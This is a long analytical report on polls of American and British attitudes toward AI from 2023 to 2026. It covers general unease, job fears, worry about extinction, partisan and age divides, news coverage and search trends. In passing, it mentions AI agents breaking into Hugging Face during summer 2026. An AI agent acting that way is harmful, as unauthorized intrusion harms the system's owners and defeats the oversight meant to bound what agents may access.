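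Other answers suggest that YouGov's respondents became less impressed with AI. YouGov (2025) reports that the share who had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% in March to 50% in June. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which more Americans felt sceptical and overwhelmed, and fewer felt excited, in March 2025 than in December. Some of the growth in negative feeling may have come from a sense that AI worked badly rather than from alarm at its progress.

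No series shows a lasting fall after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Between the last reading before that month and the first one after it, YouGov's measure fell by one point, while Pew's rose by two, Gallup's by eight and Quinnipiac's by eleven. But the later readings all date from March 2026 or after, so they would not show a fall in the autumn that had reversed by March. They also don't show when any rise began. YouGov's measure had already reached 47% before GPT-5, and the increases in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's measures could also have begun before then.

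The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) did run a survey in the gap. It questioned 2,519 adults on 7–16 October 2025, and 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The university's previous survey was in 2022, so the results cannot show whether concern changed after August. Still, disappointment with GPT-5 had not convinced most people that AI was harmless, and people can dislike what AI already does even if they think its progress has stalled.

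### Mythos Preview and the summer of 2026

The Annenberg panel is the best test of how concern responds to a single jump in AI progress. The centre interviewed people between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 took part both times. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, between the two rounds.

Interviewing the same people makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the answers have variance σ² in each wave, the correlation between a person's two answers is r, and each wave has n people. The variance of the estimated change is

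2σ²/n for two separate samples, and 2σ²(1 − r)/n for the same people twice,

because whatever is constant about a person cancels out.

The share expecting AI to have a negative impact fell by 2.4 points between the two full samples (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4) and by 1.4 points when each panel member is compared with their own earlier answer (−5.1 to +2.3). Mythos Preview and other events in those months therefore probably added no more than about two points to unease.

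Four months was long enough for the survey to detect a change in opinion, since the same panel members changed their answers to another AI question. Their opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 points overall, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

A better objection is that few respondents may have heard of Mythos Preview. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% before the announcement and 76% after it, and the share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%. The panel is therefore good evidence that a jump in AI capabilities noticed mainly by specialists has little effect on public unease, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a jump that everyone notices.

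Annenberg finished interviewing before most of that summer's incidents. Quinnipiac polled before and after them, in March and September, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life went from 55% to 53%, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting. If September's was similar, the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three, so a large rise is very unlikely.

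The survey question is probably part of the reason. AI agents breaking into Hugging Face did not change most people's day, so someone could find the news frightening and still give the same answer as before. In the same September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. The summer's incidents mostly involved autonomous agents.

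A rise in concern among Democrats could also have cancelled out a fall among Republicans, particularly after President Trump began dismissing the warnings. The October poll for ABC News gives this some support: 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, whereas the gap on Quinnipiac's daily-life question in April 2025 was only four points. But the questions differ, and party gaps are sensitive to method. For the same spring interviews, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) originally put Democrats 12 points above Republicans in expecting a negative impact. When the centre published the summer results, it assigned people to parties slightly differently, and the spring gap shrank to seven points. Party loyalty also did not fully explain views of AI before September. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found unfavourable views slightly more common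 among independents (64%) than among Democrats (61%).

### Fear for jobs

Several of these pollsters also ask whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. If job fears cause general unease, the two should usually rise and fall together.

| Pollster and period | Change in unease (points) | Change in share expecting fewer jobs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2023 to 2024 | −9 | 0 |
| Gallup, 2024 to 2025 | 0 | −2 |
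| Gallup, 2025 to 2026 | +8 | +6 |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 to March 2026 | +11 | +14 |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 to June 2026 | +1 | +7 |
| YouGov, June 2025 to spring 2026 | −1 | +10 (workers, about their own industry) |

Unease about AI and expectations of job losses rose together in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's latest comparisons, which is the best evidence for the jobs account. They did not rise together in the other four rows of the table. The fall in unease that Gallup found in 2023–24 is especially hard to explain by jobs, because three-quarters of Americans expected AI to cut jobs in both years. YouGov's earlier figures fit even worse, because the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 while views of AI's effect on society worsened.

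Far fewer people worry about their own job than expect fewer jobs overall. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. YouGov has found almost no change, with 35% of workers worried about losing their job or hours in July 2023 and 36% worried about losing their job, hours or salary in spring 2026. Dreksler and colleagues, whose data cover a longer period, report that the share of British adults worried about the automation of their own type of work rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025, and the share of Americans rose from 23% in 2021 to 31%. These increases are slow, and nothing in them suggests a response to particular releases.

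People who expect job losses are more negative about AI. In 2024, Gallup found that 88% of those who saw net harm in AI expected fewer jobs, but so did 59% of those who saw net benefits. Expecting job losses therefore does not by itself turn people against AI. Disliking AI for other reasons could also make people more likely to believe that it will cause layoffs.

Americans also have fears about AI other than job loss. In a Chapman University survey from spring 2026, AI harming politics ranked third among everything Americans feared and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to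 make protecting workers a priority, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

Although some surveys found views of AI at work getting worse, Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, found the public growing more optimistic between spring and summer. The share with a positive view of AI's effect on productivity rose nine points to 56%, and the share with a positive view of its effect on job satisfaction rose 14 points to 50%. YouGov's spring poll had found only 16% expecting AI to increase job satisfaction. The two organizations were evidently measuring different things, which is a reason for caution about any single account of how workers feel.

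### The turn among young adults

Worry about jobs seems to explain unease about AI best among young adults. Pew's measure of unease among adults under 30 rose by eight points in 2025 and another eight in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11% over the two years. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% between 2025 and 2026, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

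But young adults' turn against AI seems to have started before their job fears. Gallup's net-harm figure for under-30s rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. In 2025, young adults were still the age group most likely to think AI would create jobs, at 14%, compared with 6% of people aged 60 and over. A year later, their figure had fallen to 5%. Fear for jobs may have strengthened a change that began for other reasons.

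Polls conflict on whether young people are the most worried about employment. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But in a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

Annenberg's summer interviews suggest that young adults have a broader complaint about AI. Among adults under 30, 69% expected AI to harm employment, 11 points more than among all adults, and 67% expected it to harm the environment, 19 points more. They were also more likely to expect harm to education and the accuracy of news. Pew found that young adults are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say chatbots help it.

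Perceived progress doesn't explain the shift in concern. In a Quinnipiac poll, 54% of Generation Z and 54% of baby boomers said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### Room to rise

On some survey questions, concern about AI is already so high that it has little room to rise. In March 2026, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and the share who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy was already close to three-quarters in 2015.

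Pew's measure has more room to rise, because the 37% of Americans who were equally concerned and excited in June 2026 could have become mainly concerned, as many such people apparently did in 2023. The 52% figure isn't a natural ceiling either, since unease among people over 65 reached 61% in 2023. Unease among under-30s kept rising after 2024, which suggests that not everyone who was easily alarmed had been alarmed by 2023.

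Pew's national figure stayed flat at least partly because falling unease among people aged 50 to 64 offset the rise among the young. The share of the older group who were more excited than concerned stayed at 7% or 8%, so most of those who stopped being mainly concerned became ambivalent. Any explanation based on progress alone would have to account for why the same advances would worry one generation more and another less.

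Gallup's measure is even harder to explain by saturation. Only 31% saw net harm in 2024, so the share had plenty of room to rise, but it did not change during a year of rapid progress. Saturation also limits only increases, so it would not have stopped any of these measures from falling after GPT-5.

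## Surveys of worry about human extinction

Worry about extinction is mostly about what far more capable AI systems might do, so it should depend on progress more than general unease about AI does. Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Interview dates | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | People interviewed |
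|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | 20,810 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 18% | 28% | 46% | 1,000 |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | | | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | | | 37% | |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% | 1,112 |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% | 1,099 |

The first survey in the series is YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a one-day poll. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a trade-press summary of YouGov's results, reports the lowest level of worry.

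Worry was almost exactly the same in spring 2026 as three years earlier, although the best ECI score had risen by at least 28 points. Strong worry hadn't grown either. The share of people who were unsure rose from 13% in the first poll to 18%. Excluding them, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in spring 2026.

YouGov asked the question again in September 2026. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If each group made up 30% of adults, and 45% of everyone else was concerned, the national figure would have been about 50%. This rough estimate would be the highest in the series, four points above the first reading.

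### Was the fall in 2024 larger than chance?

Between November 2023 and the end of 2024, the total fell from 43% to 36%. The standard error of that difference, ignoring weighting, is

√(0.43 × 0.57/1,989 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,110) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. If opinion had not changed, a gap of more than 3.6 points would turn up about one time in twenty. The actual gap was seven.

Weighting increases the standard error, so it takes a larger fall to make chance an unlikely explanation. In the spring 2026 poll, the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.809², or about 1.65. If the earlier polls were similar, the standard error grows by a factor of √1.65 to 2.3 points and the threshold to 4.6. The fall still exceeds this threshold, and the design effect would have to be nearly 4 before chance became a reasonable explanation. Even the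 least favourable rounding leaves a fall of about 5.5 points, which is also above the threshold.

YouGov questioned a new sample in March 2025 and got 37%, so worry really was lower that winter. The new sample was a useful check because the lowest reading in a series is often low partly by luck, and picking it out tends to exaggerate a dip.

The survey had also grown from three questions in the first poll to a long questionnaire about AI in 2026, with the extinction question at the end. YouGov had tested the effect of context in April 2023, after critics complained that the first poll primed people to be afraid. In the second version, YouGov did not first ask whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and it moved a question about pausing AI research to later. It began with the end of humanity from any cause, listed eight other threats beside AI, and asked about concern only among people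 who thought AI could possibly end the human race. The total share concerned was again 46%. A change in the surrounding questions therefore seems unlikely to have caused a seven-point fall, though YouGov did not test the effect of a long questionnaire only about AI.

### Progress during the fall and the recovery

Actual AI progress doesn't explain the fall in worry about extinction well. Worry was lowest less than three months after OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, in the middle of the fastest progress since GPT-4.

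Perceived progress better explains the drop. Reports of a scaling wall appeared in November 2024, a few weeks before the 36% reading, and gave people who believed them a reason to worry less about superintelligence. But the previous reading was taken a year before that one, and Gallup's measure of net harm had already fallen nine points by May 2024, six months before the reports. If extinction worry fell at the same time, the reports came too late to cause it.

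The 43% reading may also have been unusually high. YouGov took it three days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, when journalists were speculating about whether a safety dispute was the reason, and less than three weeks after Britain hosted an international AI safety summit. There was no comparable burst of alarming news a year later, and its absence could explain the fall about as well as a perceived slowdown.

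DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is a cleaner test, because YouGov polled both before and after it. Investors and the press treated R1 as a leap, but the share of people worried about extinction rose only from 36% to 37%. A rise of up to about six points could go undetected in samples of this size, so a modest effect is possible. Over the same months, YouGov's measure of general unease rose by six points. If R1 affected opinion, it seems to have made people think worse of AI without making them think it more likely to cause human extinction.

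Worry then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, slightly more than sampling error would explain if the March poll was about as large as the June one. In those months, OpenAI released o3, and Google and Anthropic also released strong models. Dario Amodei warned in May that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Congress debated whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Perceived progress, cues and job fears could each explain the rise.

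Other answers in the same polls make an explanation specific to extinction less likely. YouGov also asked about everyday harms, and these are the shares of respondents who were very concerned about each.

| Possible result of AI | March 2025 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| More human dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
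| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |

All four rose by five points between March and June. A better reasoning model gives people little reason to worry about face-to-face contact, so the increase looks more like people becoming more negative about AI in general. A chance excess of worried people in the June sample is a less likely explanation, because the figures were nearly the same the following spring. Fear for jobs probably wasn't the common cause either, because the share of workers expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry was much lower in June than the previous August.

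Worry stood at 43% in June 2025, before the disappointment with GPT-5, and at 45% in spring 2026. These figures show no sign of a lasting fall, but the two polls were nine months apart, so worry could have dropped in the autumn and recovered by April.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so if worry simply followed progress, it should have changed by similar amounts in both.

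The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. If each poll included only 300 people from each group, with a design effect of 1.65, the rise among liberals would need to exceed about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance, and it was nearly twice that. The changes in the two groups differ by 20 points. This comparison combines four uncertain percentages, so its threshold is higher, at about 14 points, but the difference still exceeds it.

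The 17-point gap in worry between liberals and conservatives in September probably can't be explained by liberals having noticed the advances more than conservatives did. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, Democrats were only seven points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Even if everyone who thought so was worried about extinction and nobody else was, that difference would produce only a seven-point gap in worry. Parties and ideological groups are not the same thing, and perceptions could have diverged over the summer, but they would have had to diverge a great deal.

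The difference between liberals and conservatives is evidence that AI progress doesn't explain all of the change in worry, but it could still explain part of it. Worry rose 19 points among liberals and fell 1 point among conservatives. If events that everyone experienced raised worry by *s* points in both groups, while politics raised it by *d* points among liberals and lowered it by *d* among conservatives, then *s* + *d* = 19 and *s* − *d* = −1, so *s* is 9 and *d* is 10. Conservatives' worry could therefore have stayed nearly flat despite a moderate response to progress or to the incidents of 2026. But politics may not have affected the two groups equally, and if it moved only liberals, the shared effect would be about zero.

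The gap may have opened recently. In YouGov's poll of 31 March to 2 April 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The four-point difference between the parties is well within the margin of error, as is the five-point difference between people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 (52%) and people who voted for Donald Trump (47%). Ideology may divide people more than party does, in which case the gap could already have existed in April. Otherwise most of it appeared between April and September, a period that included the break-in at Hugging Face. Explaining the gap by the break-in is open to the same objection as explaining it by progress, since conservatives could read about the break-in too.

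Cues can explain a divergence more easily, because liberals and conservatives trust different people. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a hero of the American left, proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea, saying the United States should lead the AI race. But conservatives also heard calls for caution. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington that month where Sanders spoke, as did Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who also wanted tighter control of AI. Such mixed messages could explain why worry among conservatives hardly changed instead of falling.

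The party in the White House might also affect who worries. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and much less worried in 2026, under Trump. People may find a danger more frightening when they distrust whoever is supposed to deal with it. According to the Los Angeles Times, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in late September. Some liberals who say they fear extinction may partly mean that they don't trust this government to prevent it. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, however AI develops.

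The partisan divide is weaker on some related questions. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Blaze Media reports that 17% on both the left and the right thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether the risk was "significant", which 26% on the left and 17% on the right believed. People who are convinced that AI will destroy humanity may pay little attention to party leaders. Most Democrats and Republicans in the Los Angeles Times' report also agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

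*Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Irtafax, reports on the same survey in six countries. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. Wariness about fast AI development was common across party lines, especially in Europe and Canada, while political differences were more visible in the United States. The technology was the same in all six countries, so the American divide is probably due partly to American politics.

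### Young and old, users and non-users

Worry can also change within age groups while the national total stays flat. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026, concern had fallen 17 points to 43% in the younger group and risen 14 points to 44% in the older group. If the 2023 poll included about 200 people in each group, chance could account for changes of up to about 12 points, so both changes were probably real.

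Over the same three years, worry about extinction fell among young adults, while Pew Research Center's measure of general unease among under-30s rose by 13 points. Young people seem to have become more hostile to AI but less inclined to think it would cause human extinction.

Perceived progress may explain part of the convergence. Young people were probably quicker to try chatbots and to hear warnings about them in 2023, and older people had caught up by 2026, when equal shares of Generation Z and baby boomers told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. That would explain why worry rose among older people, but not why it fell among young people, who had even less reason in 2026 to believe that AI had stalled.

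People more familiar with AI have tended to worry more about extinction. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so general anxiety doesn't explain the gap. For the end of 2024, Nanji reports a figure of 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points higher than among the public as a whole.

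Frequent users in 2023 may have been more worried because they were younger, rather than because they noticed advances sooner, as the progress account would suggest. If using AI made people fear extinction, worry nationwide should also have risen as chatbot use spread, but it had not by spring 2026.

### Longer comparisons and British evidence

Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in early 2023 whether they worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%. The second poll came about two months after ChatGPT's release but before GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause, so the most prominent warnings of 2023 cannot explain the rise. But the polls were eight years apart, so worry could have reached 55% long before ChatGPT, for example after AI defeated the best human players at Go.

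In Britain, YouGov regularly asks people to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI rose by ten percentage points in 2023. GPT-4 came out that year, and there was also a series of public warnings about AI, including a statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The tracker does not show whether GPT-4 or the warnings caused this large rise.

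Better evidence for cues comes from Britain in September 2026, when warnings about AI were unusually direct. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, and King Charles spoke of "existential dangers". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of such statements. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four adults, and about a third of 18-to-34-year-olds, said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of the warnings. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards existed, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether.

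These people knew about the warnings and said they had acted on them. But people are poor judges of why they change their habits, and someone who had lost interest in chatbots might credit the warnings because that reason sounds nobler. Opinium's result is better evidence that the warnings reached the public than that they caused a quarter of the country to change its behaviour.

### Why the polls of 2026 do not form a trend

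Many pollsters asked about AI and extinction in 2025 and 2026, and the results vary enormously.

| Answer counted | Date | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI are among the three likeliest causes of human extinction (YouGov) | August 2025 | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | February–March 2026 | 41% | 46% | 37% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | March–April 2026 | 45% | 52% | 48% |
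| Everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence (YouGov) | Late May 2026 | 22% | | |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (*The Argument*, registered voters) | May–June 2026 | 27% | | |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Politico, by 2024 vote) | September 2026 | 63% | 72% | 61% |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University) | September 2026 | 73% | | |

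The figure for *The Argument*, an online magazine, comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Jain also found that few of the voters who expected extinction considered AI a priority.

Much of the variation comes from how the question is worded and which answers are counted as a yes. Politico's 63% includes the 26% who called the risk moderate. Without them the figure is 37%, close to the lowest reading in YouGov's series. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten survival, which is easier to accept than the claim that it *will* end the human race. Respondents might also count a disaster that most people live through as a threat to survival.

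Questions about likelihood and concern can also get different answers. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures happened to be close, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern. The difference between that 44% and the 27% in *The Argument*'s poll doesn't show that people came to see extinction from AI as less likely, because YouGov counted people who thought it only "somewhat" likely and sampled all adult citizens rather than registered voters.

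Asking people to choose between dangers changes the answers even more. In August 2025, a week after GPT-5 came out, YouGov let people pick up to three causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war while 16% chose robots or AI. A person can be quite worried about AI and still rank three other dangers above it. In the April 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth of nine causes by concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

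Ranking also reverses the difference between the parties. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, whereas the Democratic figure was higher in every other question in the table with party figures. This is probably because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and not because Democrats were less worried about AI. Comparing this poll with Politico's would suggest that Democrats went from less worried than Republicans to more worried in a year, even if neither party had changed its mind about AI.

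People report more concern about extinction when a survey names a specific cause. In April 2023, YouGov found that 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Logically, anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons must fear extinction, but a specific cause is easier to picture. This may also explain why YouGov found slightly less concern about "a technology" ending humanity in early 2026 than about AI doing so a month later, although a gap that small could be chance.

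Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said that people "relate to that" but that he didn't know where AI would end up. He could reasonably answer yes to Quinnipiac's question and no to the claim that everyone will die. Many people's views are probably about as unsettled as his, so their answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded.

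Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question contained no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also included their critics' objections. The large differences in the table come from giving people different tasks, such as rating one danger or choosing among several.

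Broader questions about AI risk don't isolate worry about extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This supports the September evidence of a partisan divide, but respondents could have been thinking of unemployment or fraud.

On YouGov's repeated question, concern about extinction rose by two points between June 2025 and April 2026, and by perhaps another five by September. Plotting the national figures in the table by date would instead show worry rising from 16% to 73% in 13 months.

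## News coverage, online searches and voters' priorities

Polls about extinction record what people say when asked, but many respondents may not think about the subject again for months. To measure how much attention AI gets the rest of the time, researchers have counted news stories and tracked Google searches, and pollsters have asked voters which issues matter most to them.

### The growth in news after ChatGPT

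*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyses 5,846 articles that mention AI, published on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The researchers used software to label the situations described in each sentence about AI, then picked out the labels related to danger, including risks, warnings, weapons and crime.

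| | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 times |
| Share of articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 times |
| Articles with danger-related language, per month | 50 | 377 | 7.6 times |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. There were over seven times as many articles with alarming language as before, mostly because there was more AI news overall.

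The true increase may be smaller, because the team found its articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. However, *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) used a different database and got a similar result. It counted 273 headlines about AI in ten European and American newspapers in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 in the six months after, about 5.2 times as many.

Articles also increasingly presented AI as the source of danger. Two of Ryazanov and colleagues' annotators each read 400 sentences containing danger-related language. By one annotator's count, the share in which AI was the threat rose from 35% to 64%, and by the other's from 31% to 67.5%. Much of the increase came from stories about fraud, cheating and other misuse of particular tools. References to unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, though these were not necessarily about extinction.

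*An Alien in the Newsroom* also gave each headline an "AI anxiety" score. The average score rose by 11% after ChatGPT's release, but it rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. The score combines nine features of a headline. The features the study considered include whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether the headline refers to the future, whether it is phrased as a question, and whether it mentions a threat such as a machine uprising. A cheerful headline about how ChatGPT will change shopping could therefore score higher than a dry one about AI fraud. The features are also only loosely related to each other, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want. The score probably reflects how editors write headlines as much as it reflects fear.

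The tone of American news is also a poor guide to alarm about AI because coverage of other subjects tends to be even more negative. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had language models judge the tone of articles that 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, more than twice the rate in the other regions, but so were 41% of the same outlets' articles on other subjects.

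Estimates of tone also vary widely between studies. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, analyzed 24,827 English-language articles from 2018 to November 2023 and classed only about 6% as negative. Two press-release services supplied an eighth of those articles, and companies rarely criticize their own products in press releases. The tone classifier was also trained on social media posts and was only about 73% accurate in a test on tweets.

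### What the peaks in coverage followed

Comparing two six-month periods can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4 or the open letter calling for a pause, both of which came in March 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of warning language in articles tripled, and that articles more often reported statements and mentioned people in leadership positions, which is a hint that cues mattered.

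Weekly counts are more useful. Xian and colleagues found that articles on companies' new technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, soon after Google introduced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. Articles on regulation and security peaked in the week of 7 May, just after the White House met the heads of large technology companies. Political events, unlike product launches, thus seem to produce news that is mainly about risk.

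The researchers matched these peaks to events by their dates, so other explanations are possible. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had left Google and begun warning about the technology only days before the White House meeting. His warnings may have prompted articles about regulation as much as the meeting did.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, journalists noticed ChatGPT early, but online coverage didn't pick up much until January and February 2023. By then Microsoft was building a ChatGPT-powered chatbot into Bing, and BuzzFeed had announced plans to use ChatGPT to create content. This delay fits the Pew survey of December 2022, which found almost no increase in unease two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

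It may also explain a surprising result in a master's thesis. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) compared the tone of American articles in the month before and the month after OpenAI released GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Tone became significantly more negative only after GPT-3, which most of the public never heard of. Most of the coverage of ChatGPT began more than a month after its release, and the search for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" would have missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, during the pandemic, so the change in tone after that release may have had little to do with AI.

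### Whether the news faded

None of these studies measures how quickly coverage declines after a peak. A researcher interviewed by the Columbia Journalism Review described a typical cycle in which talk of catastrophe and utopia is followed after a few months by more nuanced reporting, and then interest declines. The magazine doubted that this would happen with chatbots soon.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, increasing especially sharply after 2022. Yet Pew's measure of general unease was about the same in 2025 as in 2023, so years of heavy coverage did not keep adding to worry.

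Because the figures are annual, this series can't show whether interest dipped during a lull. Heavy coverage earlier in 2025 would hide a fall that autumn. Many of the articles are presumably about risks to companies and investors, which may get more coverage as AI spreads through the economy, whether or not it is improving.

Catastrophic risk appears to be a small part of AI news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, found that most of them contained no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT came out, articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks, such as human extinction, increased only modestly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares several countries, found that outlets tend to emphasize socioeconomic and environmental risks.

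News about catastrophe could therefore have declined while news about AI risk in general grew. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), an opinion piece by a critic of what it calls "AI panic", claims that the panic peaked and then fell in 2024. That would fit the drop in extinction worry that YouGov found by the end of that year. But the piece is only one person's account, and that person welcomed the decline.

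A proper test would need regular counts of news stories about AI catastrophe, and there seem to be no published counts that continue past 2023. A University of Nottingham blog post reports that a search of the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for existential risk and AI returned over 2,000 articles. Without later counts made in the same way, it is unclear whether such stories became rarer in the two lulls, or more common after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

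### Google searches

Searches are a more direct measure of public attention, because people choose what to look up. The usual source is Google Trends, which does not say how many searches people made. If *s*(*t*) is a term's share of all Google searches in some place at time *t*, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest share of any term on the chart, then the score is

100 × *s*(*t*) / *s*ₘₐₓ.

The busiest moment therefore always scores 100, whether it represents ten thousand searches or ten million.

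Adding a much more popular search term to the chart can hide a change in another term. Suppose "AI extinction" went from one search in a million to two in a million. Charted alone, its score would rise from 50 to 100. Charted beside a term that peaked at 1,000 in a million, its score would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and its line would look flat.

Google searches for AI rose sooner after ChatGPT's launch than coverage in most news outlets did. Ryazanov and colleagues report that searches surged immediately, to a level "several orders of magnitude" above the year before. The surge is clear, but Google Trends data can't establish that it was this large, because the scores are whole numbers up to 100 and can't measure an increase of much more than a hundredfold. The surge also reflects more than curiosity or worry, since many people who typed "ChatGPT" into Google probably just wanted to open it.

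Searches about the dangers of AI followed a different pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 pause letter, the statement on extinction signed by AI company heads and the British safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of teenager Adam Raine.

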